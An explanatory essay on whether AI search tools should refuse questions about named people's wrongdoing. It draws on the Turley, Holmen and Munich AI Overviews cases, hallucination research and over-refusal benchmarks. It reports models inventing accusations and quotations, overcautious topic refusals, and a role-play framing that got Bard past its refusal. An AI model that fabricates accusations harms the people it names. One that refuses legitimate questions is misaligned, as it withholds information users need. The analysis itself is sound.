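# Should AI search tools refuse questions about people's wrongdoing?

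## The 2023 proposal to block harassment questions, and the reply to it

AI systems sometimes falsely state that a named person committed a crime or was accused of misconduct. *ChatGPT Has a Sexual Harassment Problem*, a 2023 post by César Palacios-González on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, proposed making these systems decline every question about sexual harassment. The first reader to comment objected that such a ban would also block true answers, which some people need. Much of the disagreement depends on whether people use such a system to compose text or to find out what others know and have published.

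### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it. In the first and most expensive stage of training, according to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), the program processes a text one word at a time, assigns probabilities to the words that might come next, and is adjusted slightly to make the actual next word more probable in similar contexts. The finished model answers a question by continuing the text with probable words. This procedure does not check whether the resulting sentences are true. Researchers call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination or a confabulation; the second term does not suggest faulty perception.

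Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that training of this kind leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Their proof links two tasks: generating statements, and sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Anyone can use a language model as a sorter, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. Where the model sorts badly, it must also generate badly:

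$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

The term on the left is the probability that the model generates an error. On the right, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the share of statements that the model misclassifies in an even mix of valid statements and errors, and $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. The last term, $\delta$, measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are, and is usually small after the first stage of training.

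Birthdays illustrate this result. No pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so if the date wasn't in its training text, a model can't distinguish it from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Accusations against little-known people seem to be the same kind of fact, since few texts mention them and no pattern predicts them.

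Later training could make models say "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. When they asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date each time.

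*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two more explanations. One is a mathematical argument that every language model will confabulate on some inputs. The other is that human raters reward the answers they prefer during one stage of training, and they tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If that is right, a question that presupposes misconduct is risky, because agreeing with the asker means supplying an example of misconduct.

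*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, active by default, that leads it to respond that it lacks the information to answer. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a competing feature that suppresses the circuit, but an unfamiliar one, "Michael Batkin", does not. When the researchers activated the competing feature artificially, the model stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. That would be the case for many professors, whose names appear on papers and reading lists while nobody writes about their conduct. The experiment used a later model than the ones in the 2023 cases, so it only suggests how those errors arose.

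### Refusal, over-refusal and restriction by topic

A refusal is a response in which the system declines to do what the user asked. Some refusals give no explanation. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 classification of refusals, gathered 144 of these from OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical, following the pattern "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." The paper also notes that newer models vary the wording more and tend to give a reason.

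Developers train models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or fraud, and this training also leads them to refuse some harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) defines over-refusal as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible. It gives the stock example of "how to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program, which a model may refuse because of the word "kill". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a trade-off in which stronger training against harmful requests also raises the refusal rate for harmless ones that resemble them. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89, across 32 leading systems, between a model's safety score and its rate of over-refusal.

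An early test, *XSTest* (2023), put 250 harmless prompts to several models. One configuration of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% outright and another 21.6% in part, while GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright and 2% in part. Some prompts asked for public facts about real people, such as Queen Elizabeth II's birth date, and GPT-4 refused 8% of these outright.

Tests like these count a refusal as a mistake when the prompt is harmless. This works poorly for questions about wrongdoing, because the harm depends on the answer. A reply to "Has this man ever faced a fraud charge?" is harmless if it is accurate but can ruin someone if it is invented. Over-refusal should therefore be defined as declining a question that the system could have answered accurately and without undue harm. A topic-based restriction makes a system decline questions because of their subject, whatever the evidence for an answer. It produces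 over-refusal by design, because it treats a widely reported conviction the same way as an unreported rumour.

### The false accusation against Jonathan Turley

In spring 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was studying whether the makers of language models could face libel suits. He asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with newspaper quotations. The fourth example concerned Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. *Defamed by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2023) reproduces the entry, which placed him at Georgetown University Law Center and described a former student's complaint about sexual comments and attempted touching on a law school trip to Alaska. The entry included a quotation attributed to the Washington Post of March 21, 2018.

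The newspaper never published such an article. Turley had never taught at Georgetown, taken students on any trip, or been accused of harassment. The same answer appears to have contained baseless accusations against two other law professors. The Washington Post looked into the story and found that Microsoft's search engine Bing, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the claim about Turley.

Volokh's question did not name Turley or anyone else. Turley had no way of knowing that the answer existed until Volokh wrote to him.

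ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* quotes OpenAI as saying at the time that it tries to be transparent with new users about the chance of inaccurate answers and was making progress on accuracy. Soon afterwards, ChatGPT gave a different answer about Turley. *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reports that by December 2024 ChatGPT would not output his name at all.

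Similar answers came up about other people and other kinds of wrongdoing. In *Large Libel Models*, a March 2023 post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh describes asking ChatGPT what a man, "R.R.", had been accused of. Volokh and a co-author had in fact publicly accused him of arranging a scheme to obtain court orders by fraud. ChatGPT described the scheme, then added that he had pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy in 2019 and received three years of probation. When Volokh asked for its source, ChatGPT changed the date of the plea to 2018 and added a count of identity theft. It also supplied quotations at his request, attributing them to the Guardian, Reuters and the Washington Post. Volokh searched and found neither the quotations nor any sign of a prosecution.

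That conversation used GPT-3.5, the older of the two models then behind ChatGPT. Volokh asked the newer GPT-4 for at least six real crimes by real law professors, and at least four of the six it listed seemed entirely bogus, including a tax fraud for which it said a former dean had been sentenced to prison. ABA Journal reported that the cartoonist Ted Rall found ChatGPT had invented a plagiarism accusation against him. These cases don't give an error rate, because the askers chose their own prompts and published what went wrong. They do show that the fault extended well beyond harassment, and that the false entries had the features readers usually use to recognise a reliable report.

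### Palacios-González's test and argument

After reading about Turley, Palacios-González asked ChatGPT "Which UK philosophers have been accused of sexual harassment?" and variations that changed the country or the discipline, for instance to law or AI research. He expected a list of philosophers who had been accused, perhaps including some from the wrong country. The lists he got also included people who had not been accused.

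He gives three grounds for calling the latter entries false. ChatGPT had supplied checkable details that were wrong, such as a dismissal that never happened and an open letter that does not exist. Its links to news sites were bogus. Some of the people listed were also among the most famous living philosophers, so a public accusation would probably have made the news. This last ground is weaker than the other two because it infers from a lack of coverage that no public accusation was made, but the inference is reasonable for very prominent people.

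The results also changed with the wording. A colleague who asked a similar question got a different list, on which nobody had faced a public accusation, and each request for more examples produced more fabricated names. Several of the academics listed had published on sexual ethics. Palacios-González suspects that the system associated people who study the subject with people accused of misconduct, as one would expect from a program that continues text with words that often occur together. He does not say in the post how many prompts he tried or how many names were false, so his informal test is good evidence that the problem persisted after the publicity about Turley, but not of how often it occurred.

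From there his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A false accusation of sexual harassment gravely harms the person it names.
2. ChatGPT produces such accusations when users ask who has faced them.
3. Many users will believe what they read.
4. The people named have no effective way of getting the falsehood removed.
5. Anyone who wants to know about real cases can search the internet and look for authoritative sources.
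6. OpenAI should therefore stop ChatGPT from answering such questions.

In the first premise, harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been. A false accusation harms a person in this way, just as a broken arm does, and can affect their health, work, family and money. For the fourth premise, he cites OpenAI's advice to report a wrong answer with the "thumbs down" button, a remedy he finds close to ridiculous.

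Palacios-González gives the third premise the most attention. He predicts that people will commit "The-AI-Knows-Something Fallacy". They will reason that the internet holds most of human knowledge, that AIs know everything on the internet, and that AIs do not lie, so whatever an AI tells them must be true and substantiated. He considers all three assumptions faulty, but expects people to reason this way because they hear exaggerated claims about AI, consult it like an encyclopaedia and seldom check its answers. Those who check and find nothing may conclude that the AI searches better than they do.

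A later comment under the post points out that the argument could hold even if people were much less credulous. Suppose a selector has 200 applicants for a job or a prize and knows that ChatGPT fabricates. An accusation against one applicant might still be based on something real, and with 199 others to choose from, it may be rational for the selector to reject that applicant.

The fifth premise is his answer to the obvious objection that a ban also hides the real cases. He does not consider the objection very strong and gives it only a few sentences, but his conclusion depends on this premise. If true answers are easy to get elsewhere, a ban delays the asker by a few minutes, and almost any reduction in false accusations justifies it.

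### The first comment

The commenter, whose name the stored page does not show, begins with the proposal's scope, arguing that people care not only about sexual harassment but also about murder, racism, embezzlement, scientific misconduct and "a long list of other things". They often care for practical reasons, because they are choosing a collaborator, business partner or romantic partner, or want to warn others. The commenter therefore argues that not answering can be dangerous too.

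The commenter grants that blocking these questions would be fine if language models were only tools for making up texts, since a novelist or copywriter would lose little. But people increasingly see language models as the next step in search engines, and a search engine should return accurate and relevant information about things that matter to its users. Bing's repetition of the Turley story shows that language models and search engines were already being combined.

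A ban on harassment questions alone would not prevent other damage from confabulation, such as the invented fraud convictions in Volokh's example. But a ban on all questions of this type, however broadly defined, would stop people from checking things they need to check. The commenter expects this to hurt people in a weaker position most, because they have less ability, time and money to find things out by other means, and an AI search system would be a stronger gatekeeper for them.

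The commenter also takes false accusations seriously, calling it very bad to let invented claims into public discussion or even into one's own mind, and describing how AI innuendo can shift a reader's feelings about a man even when the reader knows it is only innuendo. The commenter concludes that language models urgently need to be made "reliably tied to reality". The reply argues that companies should want this anyway for commercial reasons, that the harm to people like Turley makes it a moral demand, and that libel law may require it in some countries.

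In replying to Palacios-González, the commenter does not say what OpenAI should do until its models are reliable. A company can block a topic within days, but nobody in 2023 knew how to make a model reliable. If the mathematical arguments about confabulation hold, "reliably" cannot mean "without error", at least for a system that answers everything. However, Palacios-González's third premise supports the commenter. He expects people to consult ChatGPT as they would an encyclopaedia, and the more they do so, the more a blocked topic matters and the less likely they are to look elsewhere.

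Both writers regard an invented accusation as a serious harm, so their disagreement is narrower. Writing the ban requires deciding which questions it covers, and the commenter's list has no natural end. To judge the ban, one must also compare two errors that fall on different people. A false accusation injures the person named, while a missed warning leaves the asker without a true and relevant fact about wrongdoing that they needed. Refusal may not be the only remedy. Another reader under the post wanted clearer notice that chatbots are unreliable, and a system might instead answer when it has good evidence and decline when it has none.

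## The difference between a text generator and a search tool

The first commenter would accept a ban on harassment questions in a program that makes up text, but not in a search engine. ChatGPT can be either, depending on whether we classify it by how it produces answers or by what people take those answers to be.

Text generators and search tools can be classified by mechanism or by use. In mechanism, a language model generates new text, while a search engine finds documents that other people wrote. In use, people rely on a text generator to compose text, without taking its output as a report about the world, while users of an AI search tool take its answers as reports of what is known or published. The two classifications don't always match. In 2023 ChatGPT answered Volokh's question about harassment at law schools without looking anything up, although he had asked the kind of question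 one might put to a reference librarian. Conversely, someone can ask a chatbot with full web access for a limerick.

How people use a tool matters more than how it works in deciding what to block, because a false accusation does harm when someone believes it, and a missed warning harms someone who wanted to know. How the tool works determines how a falsehood gets into an answer and whether a reader can spot it.

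### Three ways to produce an answer

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) sorts question-answering systems by where their words come from. An extractive system takes its content directly from sources, and an abstractive one writes its own. A system that retrieves sources and then writes a summary falls between the two.

The simplest abstractive system answers from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a user asks what Person A was accused of, the model will generally describe an accusation instead of declining, because such a description usually follows such a question, and fill in the details from whatever it associates with the name. GPT-3.5, for instance, falsely stated that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Henderson and colleagues suggest that this happened because he has written academic articles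 on trade secrets. Palacios-González made a similar guess about the philosophers who had published on sexual ethics.

The training text can also contain falsehoods. Developers collect too much of it to check every page, so the model may repeat a rumour from an obscure website as fact. Further training makes the model follow instructions more closely, which probably made false examples more likely when Volokh asked for at least five. In all these cases the reader has nothing to check the answer against, because the model generates any quotations and references the same way it generates the accusation.

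An extractive system uses only quotations, so it can't invent a conviction that no source mentions. Google's "featured snippets" work this way. The search engine finds a paragraph that seems relevant and highlights the part that seems to answer the question. More elaborate versions combine quotations from several pages. These systems can still mislead by quoting out of context. In 2021 a Google search for what to do when someone has a seizure returned a passage from a medical website about what *not* to do, but omitted that context and presented the passage as advice to follow. Henderson and colleagues verified the result before Google fixed it.

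A snippet about an accusation could easily include the sentence that lists the charges and leave out the next one, which reports the acquittal. Combining quotations can also turn two true sentences about different men with the same name into one false story. A reader who opens the source pages can at least see what went wrong.

Most current AI search tools retrieve documents and then write a summary. This takes four steps:

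1. The system turns the user's question into a query and runs it through a search engine.
2. It opens some of the results.
3. It adds their text to the model's context window, the text that the model can draw on while generating its answer.
4. The model writes an answer, usually with links.

The first two steps can bring up the wrong person, an unreliable site or a page that somebody planted to manipulate the model. Henderson and colleagues describe a researcher's demonstration website that could extract earlier parts of a user's conversation when ChatGPT visited it. At the fourth step the model is still predicting text, so it may drop a qualification, merge two people or add something that none of the pages contain. Some studies that Henderson and colleagues reviewed found that retrieval made answers more factual, while others found that models still confabulated when given the relevant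 documents.

They also point out that retrieval can make an error worse, because the answer seems to cite an authority. This is a serious problem for accusations. Many readers will treat a link after "he was dismissed for harassment" as evidence, even if the linked page does not mention him. An answer is grounded only if the system has retrieved and shows a source that supports each claim. Retrieval makes grounded answers possible but does not ensure them. Bing, for example, repeated the story about Turley.

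How the systems work therefore doesn't cleanly separate generators from search tools. Even a model without retrieval sometimes reproduces passages from its training text word for word, and Henderson and colleagues describe a spectrum between a search engine and a "creative engine".

### How people use these systems

Surveys have since supported the commenter's impression that people use language models to search. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries, weekly use of AI systems such as ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34% in a year. The share of people who used them each week to find information more than doubled, to 24%. NewscastStudio's *Public use of generative AI grows* (2025) puts the share for creating media, formerly the leading use, at 21%. By this measure, people now use chatbots slightly more for search than for generating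 text.

Many people also get AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot. In the same survey, 54% of respondents had seen AI-generated answers in their search results, and about half of that group said they trusted the answers.

News is a smaller part of this. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter in the Reuters Institute's 2026 report on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. These figures probably understate how often people look up somebody's record, since few would describe checking on a landlord or a business partner as getting the news. The reasons users gave are more telling, with 35% valuing the sense that they could get an answer to any question and 24% saying chatbots were the first place they went for most things. A third had asked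 a chatbot how reliable a news source was, which is a question about somebody's conduct.

Palacios-González expected many users to believe what they read, but the evidence is mixed. Among people who use AI chatbots, 44% trust news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. This level of trust is lower than the blind faith he described, though many people would still believe an accusation.

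He also expected that users would seldom check. Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source, but people tend to overstate such habits, and these are unusually keen news readers. Data on actual clicks are less encouraging. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, cites research on 300,000 search terms which found that clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when Google showed an AI summary. Some of that drop may come from people who got a correct answer and had no need to click. The Reuters Institute found that when chatbot users do click through, they are more likely than users of search engines or social media to be verifying something.

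In *Situating Search* (2022), published before ChatGPT existed, Chirag Shah and Emily Bender criticised proposals to replace search results with text from a language model. They argued that searching involves more than receiving an answer, and that reducing searchers' contact with documents makes it harder for them to verify information, learn how to judge sources and come across things they weren't looking for. The objection is particularly strong for questions about misconduct. The searcher needs to know whether an accusation came from a court's finding, a newspaper report or an anonymous post, and a fluent paragraph can hide this even when every sentence in it is accurate.

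Their criticism is a good reason to design search tools that lead people to sources. It gives less support to a bare refusal, which doesn't show the user any documents either. A company also can't easily tell people to stop using its chatbot for search while advertising it for that purpose. Henderson and colleagues note that ChatGPT carried a warning about inaccurate information while its app store listing promised "Instant Answers". Even some lawyers relied on it for legal research, and a court sanctioned them for citing nonexistent cases. Henderson and colleagues expect that as the systems improve, such warnings will stay in place long after errors have become rare, and users will find the remaining errors more surprising.

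### Four prompts about Brian Lee

To examine when a company has made a false factual assertion, Henderson and colleagues imagine four prompts that could each lead a system to write that a man named Brian Lee committed a crime:

1. The user asks what the system can tell them about Brian Lee.
2. The user asks what crimes Brian Lee has committed.
3. The user asks for factual support for the argument that he committed a robbery on a particular night in March 2023.
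4. The user asks for a story about a robbery by a person named Brian Lee.

If the system answers the open question with an invented robbery, it makes a false assertion of fact, and Henderson and colleagues think the same is likely true when the user asks about Brian Lee's crimes. A user who asks for a story knows that the result is fiction, so it doesn't defame any real Brian Lee, although a user who passed it on as fact might do so. Henderson and colleagues find the request for factual support ambiguous, because the system may be inventing details for what it treats as a story, or backing up something the user already believes.

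All four prompts could go to the same model, and it might write much the same paragraph about a robbery each time. Whether the model is acting as a text generator or a search tool therefore depends on the exchange, so a company can't decide this once for the whole product. Sometimes even the exchange doesn't make it clear, because a teacher preparing a mock trial and a shopkeeper who suspects Lee could both type the request for factual support in identical words. The system could reasonably ask whether the user wants facts or fiction, or mark the invented details as invented.

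Restricting questions by topic would work badly for these prompts. A filter for questions about crimes by named people would block the question about his crimes and the request for factual support, and probably the story too, where the danger is small. But it would let the open question through, because that user has not mentioned wrongdoing. An invented robbery might be most convincing in the answer to that question, since the user did nothing to prompt an accusation and has less reason to suspect that the system was just giving them what they asked for.

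Whether a chatbot refuses can also depend on how the user frames the question. In 2023, Google's Bard declined to answer when asked what Peter Henderson, the lead author, was accused of. When the query began with an instruction to be a great private investigator, Bard produced detailed false allegations of academic misconduct, including invented investigations and quotations. Perhaps the instruction made the request resemble role play, which models usually go along with. But a user could easily have read the reply as the result of an investigation.

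### Should a search tool answer offensive questions?

If people use a system to search, its developers arguably take on some of the responsibilities of a search engine. *Bing Chat and ChatGPT-4 Reject Queries That Mention Kike Hernandez*, Volokh's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, argues for a broad version of this view. Microsoft's Bing Chat and ChatGPT with GPT-4 were refusing any query that contained certain slurs. This blocked questions about Kike Hernandez, whose Spanish nickname is spelled like an English slur against Jews. It also blocked questions about where slurs come from, and a search for reviews of a book by the law professor Randall Kennedy that has a slur as its title.

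Volokh argues that rules against uttering slurs exist to avoid offending listeners, a reason that makes no sense when the "listener" is a computer program. AI search exists to help people learn about the world, so its developers should help them learn about every subject, including offensive ones. He sets aside blocks on information that can cause physical harm, such as how to poison people, and accepts that private companies have a legal right to refuse. But he worries that once people accept blocks on offensive subjects in AI search, the same reasoning will extend to ordinary search engines and other programs.

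On this view, a search tool should answer questions about sexual harassment as well. A defender of Palacios-González's ban could reply that Volokh's example, explaining the origin of a slur, has no victim, while a false answer about who has harassed students can injure the people it names. Volokh already makes an exception for physical harm, and losing a job over an invented accusation is a serious harm too. An invented accusation, like the one about Turley that Volokh's own question produced, also doesn't help anybody learn about the world.

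This is a good reply, but it only justifies withholding false answers. It extends to refusing the whole subject if the system cannot tell false answers from true ones, and it weakens as the system gets better at telling them apart. Volokh's argument still holds for the true answers.

The reply weakens his worry about ordinary search engines. A list of links shows what other people have written, while an AI system may produce an accusation that nobody has made. A German court decided a case on this difference in 2026.

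### The Munich judgment on Google's AI Overviews

The case (Munich Regional Court I, 26 O 869/26, 2026) concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. A publishing house and a subsidiary known for books and magazines on technology and history asked for an injunction against Google. In January 2026, a search for the name of their online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam") had produced two damaging overviews. Google's autocomplete suggested adding that word to the name.

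Both overviews began with "Yes". They linked the publishers to subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never took place, frequent name changes and paid content that customers could not open, and then advised readers on how to respond. The system had mixed in information about unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The error came at the last step of retrieval, when the model combined real pages into a claim that none of them contained.

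The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process a complaint sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search eight days later still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The publishers ended up in court even though they had lawyers, which fits Palacios-González's fourth premise that people have no effective way of getting a falsehood removed.

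German law treats an ordinary search engine as an "indirect interferer". Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that its operator becomes liable only after someone notifies it of a manifest violation. Google argued that this rule covered the overviews too, because it was only displaying other people's information automatically. Munich Regional Court I disagreed on 28 May 2026 and treated the overviews as Google's own content, for three reasons:

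- Google's system had evaluated the results and presented them in its own words and its own order. The "Yes", the list of typical scams and the advice went well beyond displaying links. Google had introduced the system and alone had influence over its algorithms.
- The overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court gave this the most weight.
- The publishers would otherwise have had a gap in their protection. They could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a falsehood that takes some investigation to expose.

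Google relied on a 2018 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which held that search engines have no general duty to check what they find, since people can't make sensible use of the internet without them. The Munich court replied that the links already make the internet usable and that an overview is an extra. Google could also compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting the people who wrote them.

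Google's other main argument was that the links made clear that the information came from third parties, and that people know they should not trust AI blindly. The court answered that most users had no reason to check an overview, because each one was a complete statement, understandable by itself, with no sign that it might be unreliable. Under German press law, a publisher can already be liable for what appears on the front page, even if the article inside would correct it, because some readers see only the front page. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links anyway.

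Google also submitted bad customer reviews, some of which complained of unjustified payment reminders and undelivered subscriptions. According to PPC Land, the court found that the reviews concerned poor service and did not show that anyone had unknowingly signed up for a subscription. But the reviews suggest that an accurate answer about this company might have been unflattering in places, and such an answer could have helped someone decide whether to subscribe.

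The court granted most of the injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It rejected two smaller claims. One concerned an allegation that appeared in neither overview, and the court would not prohibit something readers might merely infer.

The judgment is not final. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson on 12 June as saying that the company would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the way AI Overviews work in general. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* objects that Google did not explain how it distinguishes the two. There appears to be no decision on the appeal yet.

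*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, describes a different view taken by Berlin Regional Court II only days later. The court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search results, reasoning that users understand the results as summaries of other people's websites. Grünecker prefers this approach and warns that the Munich one could lead companies to block too much. Both decisions could stand, because they apply different areas of law and the Berlin one did not concern personality rights, but they conflict on what an ordinary user takes an overview to be. Each court has some support from the survey result that about half of the people who see AI answers trust them. Vetrugno expects the Federal Court of Justice to take up the wider question in an appeal from a court in Hamm.

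The Munich judgment helps both sides of the 2023 dispute. The court found that users have little reason to check such an answer, which supports Palacios-González, and it held the company responsible for what they read. The company could comply simply by showing no overview whenever someone adds "scam" to a name. The court's remark that overviews are unnecessary suggests that searchers would lose little, since they would still have the links.

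But the search engine lost its protection partly because people rely on the overview as an answer, and that reliance also means they lose something when the overview disappears. Someone who types a company's name and "scam" may be holding an unexpected invoice and wondering whether to pay it. After the publishers complained, the same search began to produce a different overview, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. If that answer is accurate, it helps both the searcher and the publisher. A ban on answering questions about scams would have removed it along with the false answers.

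How much a searcher loses from a refusal also depends on what else the page shows. For some searches about breaking news, Google already shows links to news reports instead of an AI Overview, as the Reuters Institute notes, so the user still has something to read. A standalone chatbot that declines a question may not provide any links.

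## Why questions about wrongdoing have no clear boundary

Palacios-González wanted OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from answering "such types of questions". To do so, OpenAI would have to specify which questions those are. His example concerned sexual harassment, but the harms he lists could follow from nearly any serious false accusation.

### Where the list of subjects could end

The narrowest rule, covering only sexual harassment, would probably have prevented the answer that named Turley, but not several other accusations that led to legal action. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) describes how a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and number of children, but falsely said that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering two sons and trying to kill a third. The Daily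 Upside (2025) reports that ChatGPT also falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement.

Companies have the same problem. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), clients of Wolf River Electric pulled out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices, though no government had ever sued it.

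So the rule would also need to cover murder, embezzlement and fraud. The first commenter also lists racism and scientific misconduct, and it is hard to find a principle for ending the list there.

Limiting refusals to questions about crimes would leave out most racism and much scientific misconduct, which often break no criminal law but can still end a career. It would also make the rule depend on the country, since insulting a king is a crime in only some countries.

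Accusations of sexual harassment are hard to disprove, which is perhaps the best reason to single it out, but so are accusations of racist remarks, bullying and most other things that people do in private. Holmen could show that he had no murder conviction because a conviction leaves a court record, but no record shows that a person has never harassed anyone. A tool that refused questions about harassment for this reason would therefore have to refuse questions about all of these.

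A model's errors about wrongdoing seem to depend less on the topic than on the person, so a developer would have trouble preventing them by blocking the topics the model gets wrong most often. If accusations are like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' proof, a model should do worse on an obscure teacher's record than on a famous politician's, whether the question is about harassment or tax.

### Convicted, liable, accused and rumoured

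A rule could also go by how well established the wrongdoing is. There are roughly four levels:

- **Convicted:** a criminal court has found the person guilty, which requires a high standard of proof.
- **Found liable:** a civil court has decided that a person or company wronged someone, usually because this was more likely than not. A settlement is weaker, since it normally ends the case before any court decides.
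- **Formally accused:** a prosecutor has brought charges, or somebody has sued or filed a complaint. Nobody has ruled on it yet.
- **Rumoured:** people say it, but nobody has put it to a court, an employer or a regulator.

"X was accused of fraud" describes what an accuser did, so it can be true even if the accusation is false. Palacios-González asked ChatGPT which philosophers "have been accused", so even a perfect answer might have included innocent people, and it would have left out any harasser whom nobody had publicly accused. "X was accused of fraud" also stays true after a jury acquits X, but a reader who learns nothing else will be misled.

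ChatGPT's false answers often move people between these levels. Volokh had accused R.R. of a fraudulent scheme, and ChatGPT turned the accusation into a guilty plea. A rule that allowed answers about convictions and blocked everything weaker wouldn't have helped R.R. or Holmen, because both false answers reported convictions. Applying such a rule properly would require knowing whether a conviction exists, which is what the user is trying to find out. The rule would also hide pending charges from a parent who wants to know why the football coach has stopped coming to practice.

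In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh draws a different line. He is inclined to think an AI company shouldn't have to investigate when its program accurately reports an allegation from a credible source and the person disputes it. But the company has little excuse for letting the program continue to produce quotations that appear in no source. Both kinds of output can occur in every subject and at all four levels, so a rule about topics can't separate them.

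### Nine questions put to each rule

There are three obvious ways to define which questions are forbidden. Under a word rule, the system declines any question that contains a term for wrongdoing, such as "fraud", "killed" or "terrorist". Under a person rule, it declines any question that names a living individual. Under a claim rule, it declines any question that asks whether somebody did something wrong, or who did it. The table compares these rules with the original proposal, which is limited to harassment.

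| Question | Harassment only | Word rule | Person rule | Claim rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which UK philosophers have been accused of sexual harassment? | Declines | Declines | Answers | Declines |
| Whom did Dr Crippen murder? | Answers | Declines | Answers | Declines |
| Has this roofing company ever settled a fraud case? | Answers | Declines | Answers | Declines |
| Is the technologist Jeffery Battle a convicted terrorist? | Answers | Declines | Declines | Declines |
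| What has the court reporter Jane Roe written about? | Answers | Answers | Declines | Answers |
| Who killed my sister, Ann Smith? | Answers | Declines | Answers | Declines |
| Did the jury acquit John Doe of fraud? | Answers | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Is this charity honest? | Answers | Answers | Answers | Declines |
| Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen? | Answers | Answers | Declines | Answers |

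The word rule blocks six of the nine questions. One of those six is about Crippen, whom an English court convicted in 1910 of murdering his wife. A mistake about him would hurt almost nobody now. Another comes from a victim's family, who have a better claim to an answer than most people.

The question about Battle is based on a real mix-up. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes how he sued Microsoft for $25 million in 2023 after Bing confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist whose first name is spelled slightly differently. Someone who had seen the false answer might well ask this question to check it, and the correct reply would clear the plaintiff. All three of the wider rules block that reply, as well as the news of John Doe's acquittal.

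The person rule allows the question about philosophers because it names nobody. Volokh's question about law schools didn't name anybody either, and the tool named Turley in its answer. The person rule is the only one that would have protected Holmen, but it would also make the tool useless for finding out anything about any living person.

The danger is different for the court reporter, whose name appears next to crimes in hundreds of articles. A system that associates names with nearby words might describe her as a criminal. Neither the word rule nor the claim rule would stop the question about her work, because the question is innocent.

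The claim rule is probably closest to what Palacios-González had in mind, and it blocks the most questions. It has to cover "Is this charity honest?", since a true answer might be that the director stole the donations. But then it should arguably also cover "Is this surgeon any good?" and "Should I rent from this landlord?", because most questions about whether to trust somebody are partly questions about what they have done wrong. The rule would still have allowed Holmen's question, because he only asked who he was.

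A developer could fix that by checking answers instead of questions, withholding any draft that accused someone. This would have caught the story about Holmen, but it would also block an answer to "Who was Dr Crippen?" that mentioned the murder and a president's biography that mentioned scandals. The check would detect accusations without establishing whether they were true.

### How developers build restrictions

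Whichever rule a company chooses, the software that applies it will add its own errors. The simplest tool is a name filter, which stops an answer when a listed name comes up. It blocks harmless facts about that person and about anyone else with the same name, and it does nothing for people who aren't on the list.

A keyword filter blocks questions that contain certain subject words. It can block an innocent question, as Bing Chat's trouble with Kike Hernandez showed, and it will miss "Why did he leave the university so suddenly?" A classifier, a second model that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, can do better with hints like this. But somebody has to choose the score at which it blocks. A low threshold will stop questions about detective novels, and a high one will miss the euphemisms people use for delicate matters.

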